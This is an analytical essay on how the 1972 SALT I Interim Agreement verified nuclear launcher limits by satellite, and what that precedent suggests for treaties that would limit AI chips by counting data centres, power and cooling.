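# Counting visible infrastructure instead of hidden AI chips: the precedent of SALT I launcher limits

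## Why a treaty might count the container and not the contents

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 was one of the first agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear missiles. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969 and also produced a treaty on missile defences. The agreement limited missile launchers, meaning fixed silos on land and tubes on submarines, but not the number of missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it also set no limit on warheads and did not cover bombers. Limiting launchers was practical because satellites could photograph silos but not missiles inside a factory.

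Some researchers now want governments to agree on limits for AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. Like missiles, chips can be kept under roofs, and they are far smaller. But large numbers of them are housed in big buildings that need heavy cooling, a great deal of electricity and fast network links, and some of this is visible from outside. A treaty could perhaps limit the buildings, the cooling or the power supply instead of the chips themselves. Whether that would work depends on how tightly the visible infrastructure constrains the number of hidden chips.

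### A promise that nobody can check

A limit on a weapon is worth little to a country that cannot tell whether its rival is keeping to it. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weak verification does less to deter cheating and makes it less likely that anyone will stop the cheating in time. It also leads an honest party to wonder whether it is the only one complying, and that party may then break the limit first to be safe.

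The argument assumes that each side would gain by cheating, or would cheat if it suspected the other. If neither is true, a limit can hold even when no one can verify it. Baker gives the example of the 2002 Moscow Treaty. US intelligence agencies doubted that they could verify Russian compliance on the treaty's own terms, but expected Russia to comply anyway because a large arsenal is expensive to maintain. That reasoning does not apply to AI chips, because the people who own them mostly want more. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, put the most powerful AI data centre of 2026 at fourteen times the computing capacity of the leading ones of mid-2024.

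The obvious remedy is to send inspectors, who can open a door and count. Soviet negotiators turned that down for SALT I because they feared espionage, as Baker recounts. The two governments fell back on "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, used to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. They also promised not to interfere with each other's, as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains. In practice this meant pictures from orbit, on the account of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. (Later US–Soviet treaties did let inspectors through the gate.)

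Once both sides had ruled out inspectors, they could usefully limit only what the sensors could detect. A satellite can photograph the lid of a silo, but not a missile on the floor of an assembly plant or the number of warheads under a nose cone. It cannot photograph a chip in a rack either.

### The objects and the units

A silo is a vertical concrete shaft in the ground, with a heavy lid, that holds one intercontinental missile ready to fire. A submarine launch tube is an upright cylinder in the hull, with a hatch on top and one missile inside. The term "launcher" covers both. A missile may carry one warhead or several. If each of several warheads can go to a separate target, the set is called a MIRV, short for "multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles".

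An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Technicians mount chips in servers and stack the servers in racks. The racks fill a server hall, a building or room that houses computing equipment in a data centre. A state's or company's chip stock is every AI chip it holds, including those still in boxes, and a chip ceiling is an agreed upper limit on that stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

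Chips differ greatly in computing power, so the number of chips says little about their total capacity. Analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second. 8-bit arithmetic is fast, fairly imprecise and common in AI work. A chip that can do twice as many of these operations per second as an H100 counts as two. The unit is convenient but crude because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, and two chips with the same rating can differ in how much useful work they do.

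Three more terms concern electricity. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, in megawatts. That includes ordinary processors, storage and network switches as well as AI chips. Facility power is IT power plus what cooling, power conversion and lighting use. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio between them:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

The ratio of a data centre's facility power to its IT power can never fall below 1. The 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database have a total of 19.6 gigawatts of facility power and 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, a ratio of about 1.3, so the sites need roughly 3 more megawatts for every 10 that reach the computers. These figures are capacities. Actual use typically averages 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because equipment stands idle or is down for maintenance.

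The same database lists just over a million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of IT power for OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's staff study satellite images, permits and company statements, then use models to estimate power and computing capacity, so the database already uses visible things as a proxy for hidden ones. Anyone who uses these figures to show that power tracks chips should first check whether Epoch calculated the chip figure from the power figure.

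### Why anyone wants a chip ceiling

The fullest case comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They fear that developers will build AI much smarter than people before anyone knows how to control it, and that human extinction could follow. They also list misuse by malicious actors and instability between great powers as risks, and expect that some governments might back limits for those reasons alone. They say AI progress depends on specialised chips and better algorithms. Chips are much easier to control than algorithms because they are expensive physical objects and frontier development takes thousands of them.

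A state that cannot assemble many chips therefore cannot do the largest training runs, whatever its intentions. The draft puts its main limit on the amount of computing in a training run and uses control over chips to enforce it. A ceiling on the chip stock is a blunter version of the same idea. It is appealing because it only requires counting the chips, without finding out what they are doing.

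Scher and colleagues concede many drawbacks to their proposal: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and verification might leak secrets. The objection most relevant to a ceiling is that algorithms keep improving, so a fixed number of chips yields more capable AI each year. They propose restricting some research as well, but checking compliance with that is far more intrusive than counting chips.

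No such ceiling appears to be in force in December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and what Washington and Beijing have announced since then covers other matters. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed on a channel for talking about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November they agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and its account of the deal includes no limit on chips. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, which does not suggest that a ceiling is close.

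The United States has set numerical limits on AI chip exports. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let most US trading partners order up to 50,000 H100-equivalents each until 2027 before a further licence requirement applied, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. The Commerce Department then told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. A later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), made it possible to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, provided that shipments of a product to China and Macau are no more than half of its shipments to American customers. Neither rule limits how many chips a country may hold, and a country that makes its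 own can add as many as it likes.

Counting the chips themselves as they leave the factory is a serious alternative. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory onward is feasible today. But somebody has to grant access to the factories and the shipping records, and tracking new chips does not find those already sold. Counting visible infrastructure needs nobody's permission, which was also the attraction of counting silos in 1972.

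### Four tests for a proxy

Many visible things accompany hidden ones but would not be useful to limit. Missile bases have car parks, for example, but a treaty limiting car parks would not limit missiles. The following four tests are a working tool for this comparison, and no treaty body applies them. The more fully a proxy passes all four, the more suitable it is as the basis for a limit.

1. It is visible from outside. A rival can count it with national technical means, and hiding one is difficult or very expensive.
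2. It is necessary for using the hidden item. A missile that can fly from the back of a lorry escapes a count of silos.
3. It is slow to build. If construction takes years, the other side has time to see it and respond. If it takes a week, the limit invites breakout, a rapid rise above the agreed number using items prepared beforehand.
4. It can hold only a bounded amount. One silo takes one missile. If it could take one or fifty, a count of silos would say next to nothing about missiles.

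The UN board has a list that looks similar, arguing that computing power is a good place to verify AI because it is necessary, detectable, excludable (one can keep it from somebody), quantifiable and concentrated in few hands. But these are properties of computing power, and a proxy for it, such as the building that houses the chips, may not share them. Frontier AI may well need chips, but the claim that those chips need a particular kind of building requires separate evidence.

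Suppose a country has 100 silos, each with room for one missile, and no other way to launch. A rival can count the silo lids from orbit and conclude that at most 100 missiles are ready to fire. This proxy count gives only an upper bound because some silos may be empty, though empty silos still use up the country's allowance. The country owns 250 missiles, 150 of which are in warehouses. If each missile carries one warhead this year and five after a refit next year, the number of warheads ready to fire rises from 100 to 500, but satellite images don't show the increase.

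The arithmetic is short. Let N be the number of launchers, k the most missiles that one launcher can hold, and w the most warheads that one missile can carry. Then:

missiles ready to fire ≤ N × k

warheads ready to fire ≤ N × k × w

Satellite images show the number of silos, N, and each shaft is only big enough for one missile, so k is 1. The images don't show w, the number of warheads per missile. Counting silos therefore puts a firm upper bound on the missiles in them, but it gives no bound on warheads without a separate limit on w. Neither calculation uses the total of 250 missiles that the country owns. For a server hall, k would be the number of AI chips it can house and run, and w would be the H100-equivalents per chip.

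### Ready for use, or merely owned

Baker explains that in arms control, "deployed" usually means ready to launch, so a warhead on a usable missile is deployed, while one in a warehouse with no quick way to launch it is not. A limit on launchers is therefore a limit on what is deployed. Such a limit can make sense for a government worried about a surprise attack, because it cares most about what could arrive within the hour, which excludes missiles in crates.

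How much comfort this gives depends on how long it takes to make a stored missile ready to launch. If crews in the invented country need two months to reload a silo, the 150 spare missiles would hardly matter in a short war. If they can reload overnight, the threat is closer to 250 missiles than to 100. Spare missiles also make new silos more dangerous, because each silo can be loaded as soon as it is built. The third test matters most here, because slow construction gives others time to react before the stored missiles can be deployed.

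The same distinction exists for AI, because a chip in storage computes nothing. A limit on server halls or power would restrict the chips that are running, while a limit on chips themselves would also cover those in storage. But unlike a missile, which flies once, a chip works for years, and its computing adds up. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running for twelve months supply as much computing as 120,000 running for one month, if the software uses both equally well. A limit on running chips therefore slows a large training run, but doesn't cap its size unless the rule also limits how long the run may last.

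## How SALT I counted silos and submarine tubes

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force on 3 October. The full text, in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), has eight articles, a protocol on submarines and agreed statements about what its terms meant. The agreement was to last five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner, and either side could leave on six months' notice.

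### The freeze on land

Article I barred both sides from starting construction of additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972, and the two delegations agreed to observe this ban from the day of signature. Each side could still finish launchers already under active construction. The Department of State (1972) explained in its letter submitting the agreement to Nixon that neither side could resume work that had stopped earlier.

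The article freezes launchers without giving a number, so Moscow did not have to confirm how many it had or of what kind. The familiar totals of 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers appear in the same letter, where the Soviet figure is an American estimate ("about 1,618") of everything in service or under construction on 26 May. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) divides the Soviet total for that October into 1,527 launchers in service and 91 unfinished. Of the 1,618, 134 were open pads for older missiles, although the Arms Control Association calls them all silos.

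The freeze also made the analysts' job easier. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) notes that the ban on new starts in effect barred either side from relocating a launcher. Any new silo was therefore a violation unless it was for testing or training. Had relocation been legal, an analyst who spotted a new excavation would have had to determine whether an old silo elsewhere had really gone out of use. American officials had worried about this in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), an interagency study that prepared the US position for the talks. They thought it would be hard to tell from outside that an abandoned silo was unusable unless its owner had blown it up and left a crater.

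Under that exception, the two sides agreed only that the number of test and training launchers would not rise significantly. The CIA counted about 85 Soviet launchers used for test and practice firings and another 20 or so used for training at operational bases. It thought a little over half of them would be available against the United States at any given time, though probably not on constant alert.

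Counting silos is less informative if they can be enlarged to take bigger missiles, so Article II barred converting launchers for light missiles, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ones. In 1972 the only modern heavy missile was the Soviet SS-9, with 288 launchers in service. The CIA thought it was also the only Soviet missile that might be powerful and accurate enough to threaten American silos.

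An agreed statement added that neither side would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos when modernising them, and the two chief negotiators took this to mean no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The wording is loose, and if it allowed a 15 per cent increase in both diameter and depth, a silo's volume could grow by about half (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52). According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, complained in June 1972 that the Soviets did not understand the silo rule, although the Americans had spent a long time explaining it.

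The Soviet delegation refused to accept a common definition of a heavy missile. The American delegation then put its own on record, defining one as any missile significantly larger in volume than the Soviet SS-11, the largest light missile in service. This definition only stated what Washington would object to.

### Trading old launchers for new tubes

The Soviet Union was in the middle of a large submarine building programme and intended to continue it, so a plain freeze on submarines would not work. The Protocol therefore set numerical limits and allowed each side to exceed a base level only by giving up older launchers.

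| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed land-based launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes allowed without a trade | 656 | 740 |
| Most tubes allowed after trades | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history, gives the US limit as 744 missiles on 44 submarines. The 744 is almost certainly an error, because the Protocol, the Department of State letter and a NATO (1973) paper all give 710.

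The trade was one for one. For every tube above 740, the Soviet Union had to dismantle an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a tube on an older submarine. The 210 extra tubes it could gain this way are close to the 209 old ICBM launchers that the CIA counted in October 1972, which suggests that the negotiators had those launchers in mind. The grand total would stay where it was. If the Soviets traded only land launchers they would end with 1,408 on land and 950 at sea, which makes 2,358, the same as 1,618 plus 740. (The NATO paper has 2,359, one more than its own figures add up to.)

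Later numbers fit this pattern. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a Congressional Research Service paper, put the Soviet inventory of December 1979 at 1,398 ICBM launchers and 950 submarine tubes. That was 220 fewer ICBM launchers than in 1972 and exactly the permitted number of tubes.

Limiting both boats and tubes gave the Soviets a reason to build submarines with more tubes. Their submarines in service in 1972 mostly had 16 tubes, but by October the shipyards had launched a longer model with 12, and the CIA expected most later boats to be like it. A fleet with 31 of each would use up all 62 permitted submarines but have only 868 tubes. To get near the limit of 950, the Soviets would need a boat with more tubes, and the CIA thought a new construction hall at the Severodvinsk shipyard might be for one.

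The Soviet Union had diesel submarines, known in the West as the G class, that carried short-range missiles. Its negotiators had refused to include these submarines' tubes in the 740, and under the Protocol the tubes would count only if the Soviets fitted them with modern missiles. Paul Nitze, a former Secretary of the Navy, objected that these submarines had once patrolled within range of the United States. The CIA's representative replied that they had not done so since at least 1967.

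### What the cameras could see

The United States watched Soviet silos and shipyards mainly with satellites that photographed them on film and dropped the film to Earth in capsules. The Space Review describes what each type of satellite did. CORONA, which first succeeded in August 1960, covered large areas at low resolution, but clearly enough to show buildings, submarines and aircraft. GAMBIT took much sharper pictures of chosen sites. HEXAGON, first launched in June 1971, covered as much ground as CORONA with detail close to GAMBIT's.

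Satellite photography was slow, but silos took even longer to build. Before the talks opened, planners expected to fly about four HEXAGON missions a year, or one every three months on average. If the Soviets were respecting the freeze, the 91 launchers still unfinished in October 1972 must have been under construction since before 26 May, more than four months earlier. A hole left open that long would probably appear in at least one set of photographs before the lid went on, unless cloud got in the way. A missed launcher would also still be there on the next pass.

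The 1969 American study expressed "high confidence" in verifying a limit on fixed ICBM launchers within close tolerances, and in monitoring the number of missile submarines and their launchers. But it warned that small violations might go unnoticed, and that the Soviets might put ICBMs into the 135 silos built for shorter-range missiles without detection. Officers of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, thought even this assessment was too optimistic. One wrote that the office's main concern had been to moderate the "patent optimism" about verification in the policy drafts.

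Submarines were a different problem because workers assembled them indoors. Analysts could see sections of hull lined up outside the construction hall, then nothing until the boat came out. After the launch, workers fitted it out at the quayside, and then it went on sea trials. In early June 1972, CIA analysts were still unsure how many tubes some of the new boats had. Bruce Clarke of the CIA told the Verification Panel, the committee of senior officials that handled SALT in Washington, that 10 to 13 of these boats might have 12 tubes instead of 16.

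The submarine count mattered because it affected when the Soviets had to start scrapping old launchers. The agreed statements tied the start of dismantling to the sea trials of a "replacement" submarine, but did not settle which boat would be the first replacement. The Soviets claimed 48 submarines at sea or under construction, which at 16 tubes each made 768 tubes. That was already above the 740 threshold, so on one reading the next boat to enter the construction hall would be a replacement. But the Soviets counted a boat as "under construction" from the time its hull arrived in the hall, and the Americans could not be sure when that happened. Gardiner Tucker of the Defense Department granted that boats under construction were a problem, "but we can keep track of them when they go to sea".

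The panel leaned towards counting from the construction hall. Under the simpler rule in the letter dated 10 June, dismantling had to begin no later than when the nuclear-powered submarine carrying the 741st tube entered sea trials. The negotiators had tied the count to a stage when an outsider could observe the submarine.

### Protecting the view

Counting by satellite fails if the other side blinds the satellites or covers its silos, and Article V addressed both. Each party would use its national technical means of verification, such as satellites, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification of the agreement. The concealment rule did not require either party to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or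 overhaul practices".

The last clause allowed the Soviets to keep building submarines in roofed halls, because that was already their practice. It would not have covered a new roof over a silo field. The American delegation said for the record that it attached importance to applying Article V to submarines that were being fitted out or were in their berths.

The article does not mention satellites. Neither government discussed its spy satellites in public, and that June the Verification Panel was still arguing over whether to admit to Congress that the United States used them. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, saw no harm in admitting it and said that the secret had been "a king without clothes for the last ten years". The representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want the satellites mentioned.

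The protection covered only the checking of what the agreement limited, as William Harris pointed out in *Breakout*, a RAND Corporation draft of about 1976 for the US arms control agency. Either side could hide anything else. Harris also thought that the reference to international law left Moscow an opening, because Soviet jurists had long distinguished between peaceful observation from space and espionage, which they called illegal. The Americans had tried to close that gap. According to The Space Review, they planned to record an understanding that current practices could continue, and the Soviets at first agreed to stay silent, but said in February 1972 that the article was adequate without it.

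The two governments could take questions that photographs left open to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body set up under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day. One side could raise something odd in its satellite images, and the other could explain it if it chose to. Lowenthal stresses that the commission was not a court. It heard no evidence and gave no verdicts, so a complaint did not guarantee a remedy.

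The commission also had to agree on how to destroy a launcher so that the other side could see it was gone. Lowenthal outlines the procedures, though the details were still secret in 1982. For a silo, crews removed the cables, cut the power connections, blew it up and filled the hole with dirt. For a submarine, they could scrap the whole boat, cut out the section with the tubes and weld the remaining parts together, or remove some of the tubes and weld plates over the gaps. American intelligence followed the work. In October 1976 George Bush, then head of the CIA, sent the Verification Panel the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction of Older ICBM Launchers* (1976).

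### Why launchers became the unit

According to the 1969 study, the United States had told the Soviet Union in 1967 and 1968, before the talks began, that it wanted an agreement on launchers rather than missiles, in order to simplify verification. The study gives two reasons for keeping to that plan. The first is that missiles, unlike launchers, "cannot be counted accurately". The second is that a country's strategic strength depends more on its number of launchers than on its number of missiles. The study did not consider limits on missile production, except for mobile systems, because checking such limits would require intrusive inspection.

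The second reason is weaker than the first because it assumes that spare missiles are of little use without spare launchers. But it shows that the planners thought launchers were closer to what mattered, not merely a convenient stand-in.

Critics put more emphasis on how easy launchers were to count. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II* (1979), a magazine article attacking the next round of talks, complained that American intelligence had begun counting launchers because silos are large and hard to conceal. Harris argued more generally that negotiators are tempted to limit what they can verify, even when other things matter more to the strategic balance. Lowenthal wrote more cautiously that the launcher limits "in part" reflected what the United States could monitor.

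The remaining reasons were political, and the 1969 study states them fairly openly. The United States had no plans to add ICBM launchers or submarine tubes, but it planned to put MIRVs on 514 of its land-based missiles and to convert 31 of its 41 missile submarines to carry them. The Soviet Union was adding launchers of both kinds. A freeze on launchers would therefore stop the Soviet buildup and leave the main American programme alone. The study lists this as a possible tactical advantage of opening the talks with such an offer.

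The difficulty of verification does not fully explain why SALT I left out MIRVs. The study concluded that the United States could verify a ban on testing MIRVs for land-based missiles with high confidence if the two sides agreed to it before the Soviets finished their tests. For submarine missiles, the chance of detection was only about even. Verification also does not easily explain why bombers were left out, since CORONA satellites could photograph them on their airfields. The United States had 581 heavy bombers in 1969 and the Soviet Union had 140 to 150.

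Politics also shaped the unequal totals. The OSD Historical Office explains the higher Soviet ceilings as compensation for the American lead in warheads and accuracy. The Soviet delegation also argued that Britain and France had missile submarines, and it claimed the right to build more if America's allies did. The United States rejected this. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, predicted complaints at home that nothing had been done to reduce the offensive threat. The need to verify therefore explains why the agreement counted launchers and not missiles, but not which weapons it covered or how many each side could keep.

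### Silos and tubes against the four tests

A silo is easy to see and count. It cannot move, it takes months to build, and an analyst who doubts last year's count can repeat it. A submarine's tubes are out of sight while it is in the construction hall, and the submarine is designed to be hard to find once it sails. Analysts therefore had to count submarines as they left the yard and keep each one in the total until its owner cut it up.

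A large missile does not strictly need a silo, because it can also travel on a vehicle. The 1969 study estimated that the Soviets might deploy 100 to 300 mobile ICBMs before the United States noticed, and it favored a complete ban, under which a single sighting would prove a violation. The American delegation proposed a ban but dropped it on 20 May 1972 to get the agreement finished, so the agreement did not limit mobile ICBM launchers. The delegation instead declared that the United States would consider any deployment of them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. In October, the CIA thought the Soviets were unlikely to deploy mobile ICBMs, partly because of that warning, although the head of Air Force intelligence disagreed.

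Both kinds of launcher were slow to build. William Hyland of the National Security Council staff told the Verification Panel that four more Soviet boats would take about six months. At that rate the Soviets would add eight boats a year, with 96 to 128 tubes, or 13 to 17 per cent of their base level of 740. Washington would have had time to respond to an increase of that size. But Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defense, warned that the Soviets could build nine or ten submarines during the five years, keep them out of the water, and send them all to sea when the agreement ended. Smith answered that either side could build as many as it liked so long as it did not launch them, but that a move of this kind would be clear bad faith and grounds for withdrawal. Counting boats only when they left the construction hall made the count reliable, but it left this kind of breakout possible.

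The rules on heavy missiles and silo dimensions roughly limited the size of the one missile in each silo. In the ABM Treaty, negotiators went further. They banned rapid-reload systems and launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time, and agreed that no interceptor would carry more than one independently guided warhead. The Interim Agreement has no equivalent rules for offensive missiles.

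## What the launcher count let through

The launcher count held up fairly well. In September 1979 Raymond McCrory of the CIA told senators he had no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). But between 1972 and 1979 each side added about 3,000 warheads without breaking the agreement.

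The figure of 3,000 comes from William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. *Reflections: The SALT Process* (Moynihan, 1979) quotes him and puts the Soviet total for 1979 at about 5,000 warheads, which implies about 2,000 in 1972. The United States had started with more warheads than the Soviet Union (OSD Historical Office), so an equal increase left it ahead. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was dismayed to learn these figures so late. He wrote that a launcher was a hole in the ground, which could do almost no harm by itself.

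### More warheads on each missile

MIRVs account for most of the growth. A missile with MIRVs carries a small manoeuvring stage on top of its main engines. After those burn out, the stage turns towards one aim point after another and releases a warhead at each. Refitting a missile with MIRVs doesn't change the silo, so satellite photographs of the lid before and after would show the same launcher.

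The heaviest Soviet missiles show how large the effect could be. Moynihan counts 308 launchers for the SS-9, the Soviet heavy missile of 1972. Its replacement, the SS-18, had flown with as many as ten warheads by 1979, according to the text of SALT II in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. If every SS-9 carried one warhead and every SS-18 carried ten, a complete changeover works out like this:

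before: 308 launchers × 1 missile × 1 warhead = 308 warheads

after: 308 launchers × 1 missile × 10 warheads = 3,080 warheads

The United States had 1,054 silos. The changeover would take the Soviets from fewer than one heavy-missile warhead for every three of those silos to almost three for each.

Pentagon planners worried about that ratio because it rewards whoever fires first. One missile with ten accurate warheads can destroy several missiles in their silos, and each of those may carry several warheads of its own. The OSD Historical Office describes a fear that a couple of hundred such Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force, America's main land-based missiles. But in 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a first strike on Minuteman extremely unlikely, and analysts at the National Security Council pointed out that American submarines would survive to retaliate. They were arguing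 about accuracy, explosive power and Soviet intentions, none of which a launcher count could measure.

The American programme began earlier and was just as invisible to a launcher count. Under the plans of 1969, 514 land-based missiles would carry MIRVs. The missile in question, Minuteman III, went into its silos with three warheads, so that part of the plan added about 1,000 warheads (514 × 2), some of them before 1972. The 31 submarines in the plan had 496 tubes. The United States tested their new missile, Poseidon, with up to fourteen warheads, although that is a maximum and not necessarily the load it carried on patrol. (The owner of a server hall can do something similar by replacing old chips with more powerful ones.)

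### Bigger missiles in the same silos

American negotiators hoped that the 1972 rules on converting and enlarging silos would also limit missile size. Three days before the signing, Brezhnev irritably told Kissinger, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes", according to a transcript quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Kissinger replied that it was more complicated than that.

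*Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (Heritage Foundation, 1978), a critical review of the State Department's report on Soviet compliance, lists the volume of the SS-11, a light missile, as 69 cubic metres. It lists about 100 for the SS-19, which began to replace the SS-11 in the same silos. The new missile was therefore about 45 per cent larger, yet American intelligence did not find that the Soviets had enlarged any silo by more than the permitted 10 to 15 per cent.

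The allowance accounts for some of the extra room, since widening a cylinder by 15 per cent adds 32 per cent to its volume (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32). That is still less than 45 per cent, so unless the Soviets also deepened the silos, the SS-19 must have filled space that the SS-11 had left empty. The size of a silo therefore only loosely limits the size of the missile inside it.

The SS-19 was a heavy missile under the United States' 1972 definition, which the Soviets had never accepted. The Soviets first tested it in April 1973, but American analysts needed more time to work out its volume, and the United States raised the matter in early 1975. The Soviets answered that nothing in the agreement prohibited the missile, and Moynihan concedes that they were right.

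American officials later disagreed about whether they should have foreseen this. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in a passage that Moynihan quotes, called the Soviet ability to fit the SS-19 into a slightly enlarged silo "unanticipated". But Sidney Graybeal, who had worked on the SALT I delegation and then became the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the negotiators knew larger missiles were on the way. By his account, the silo rule had the narrower purpose of keeping the SS-9 out of silos built for the SS-11, and it achieved that.

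Graybeal was defending a rule he had helped negotiate, but his explanation of why the Soviets refused a limit on missile volume is persuasive. He said they already knew how big the SS-19 would be. Their refusal was a reason to expect a larger missile, and the American statement did nothing to prevent one. Graybeal also said that statements by one side were not binding and that silence from the other did not mean consent.

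### Spare missiles and the fear of reloading

In Bennett and Kupperman's *The Battle Over Verification* (1979), a pair of opposing articles, Charles Kupperman complained that SALT II, like SALT I, put no limit on the missiles that each side built and stored. Kupperman was a defence analyst with the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed SALT II. A change in how the Soviets launched some of their missiles made these spares more worrying.

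In an ordinary "hot" launch, the engine ignites inside the silo. The exhaust scorches the walls and equipment, and crews must repair the damage before reusing the silo. In a cold launch, compressed gas pushes the missile out and the engine ignites above the ground. The Soviets used cold launch for the SS-18 but not the SS-19.

Cold launch worried American analysts for two reasons. A silo that does not have to channel exhaust can hold a wider missile. Colin Gray, a defence analyst quoted by the Heritage Foundation, thought the usable diameter could grow by up to half. Cold launch also leaves the silo largely intact, so a crew might reload it. If each of the 308 heavy-missile silos could fire twice, they could launch 6,160 warheads instead of the 3,080 calculated above, but satellite images would still show 308 launchers.

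Reloading a silo would be difficult. A crew would have to bring a missile weighing many tonnes to the silo, lower it in, prepare it for flight and check it, perhaps after a nuclear attack on the base. The United States raised eight questions about Soviet compliance before September 1979, and none concerned reloading, possibly only because SALT I did not forbid it. The fear was that the silos made reloading possible.

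### Missiles on vehicles

The Americans' only safeguard against mobile intercontinental missiles was their own unilateral declaration of 1972. The Soviets tested one such missile, the SS-16, and used its first two stages to make a shorter-range mobile missile, the SS-20, which no agreement limited. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts came to believe that the Soviets had tested the SS-20 with some 2,000 pounds of ballast. Replacing the ballast with fuel, or adding a third stage, might give the missile intercontinental range. The State Department replied that the SS-20 as deployed could reach western Alaska but not the 48 contiguous states, and that the United States would detect the flight tests that a longer-range version would need. This was a reasonable answer, but it relied on watching tests. Counting launchers would not have revealed a longer-range version, because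 the same vehicle could carry either one.

It is hard to tell whether the American declaration had any effect. Graybeal said only that it might have. In September 1979 Senator John Glenn cited a report in *Aviation Week* that some intelligence analysts believed the Soviets had deployed 40 SS-16s. McCrory answered, but the published transcript omits the reply.

By then the Americans wanted mobile missiles themselves. That same month President Carter announced plans for 200 MX missiles with ten warheads each. Moynihan writes that vehicles would move each missile unpredictably among a couple of dozen launching points so that the Soviets could not target it. The plan would have meant nearly 5,000 launching points, and a Soviet analyst could not have learned the number of missiles by counting those points.

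### Three disputes about compliance

The gaps so far were all legal. The two governments also accused each other of violations and took these complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission. Three of the disputes tested the launcher count directly.

In 1973 American satellites found the Soviets digging about 150 new silos in their missile fields. The Heritage Foundation reports that these were cylindrical, with doors that could be blown away and suspension equipment like a launcher's. If they were launchers, the Soviets had exceeded the freeze by about 9 per cent. The Soviets said the silos were launch-control facilities, the protected underground posts from which crews fire the missiles. The United States discussed the matter with them in 1975 and 1976, reviewed its own intelligence, and closed the case in early 1977 on the basis that the silos were "currently used" for launch control.

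The Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles, but complained that the State Department did not say whether the Soviets had dismantled the old control posts. If they had not, the new silos might be available for another use. Although satellites had found every new silo, it took about four years to settle what the silos were for.

The second dispute concerned the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos while working on them, which also hid the work from Soviet satellites. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet complaint. The Americans objected to much the same thing in early 1977, when they saw a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range. They argued that a cover could hide a forbidden enlargement of the silo. The Soviets maintained that the agreement did not apply to that silo, but later removed the net.

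The last case involved the exchange of old launchers for new submarine tubes. Once a submarine with replacement tubes began sea trials, the Soviets had four months to finish dismantling the launchers those tubes replaced. In early 1976 they missed the deadline for 41 old land-based launchers. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and agreed that no more such submarines would start sea trials until the overdue dismantling was finished.

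Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of. He thought it broke the commission's dismantling procedures but not the limit, because he did not believe the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the limit allowed. The procedures were meant to disable a launcher so thoroughly that restoring it would take longer than building a new one. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking rules that protect a treaty was not at least a technical breach of it, and McCrory said he would leave that to the lawyers.

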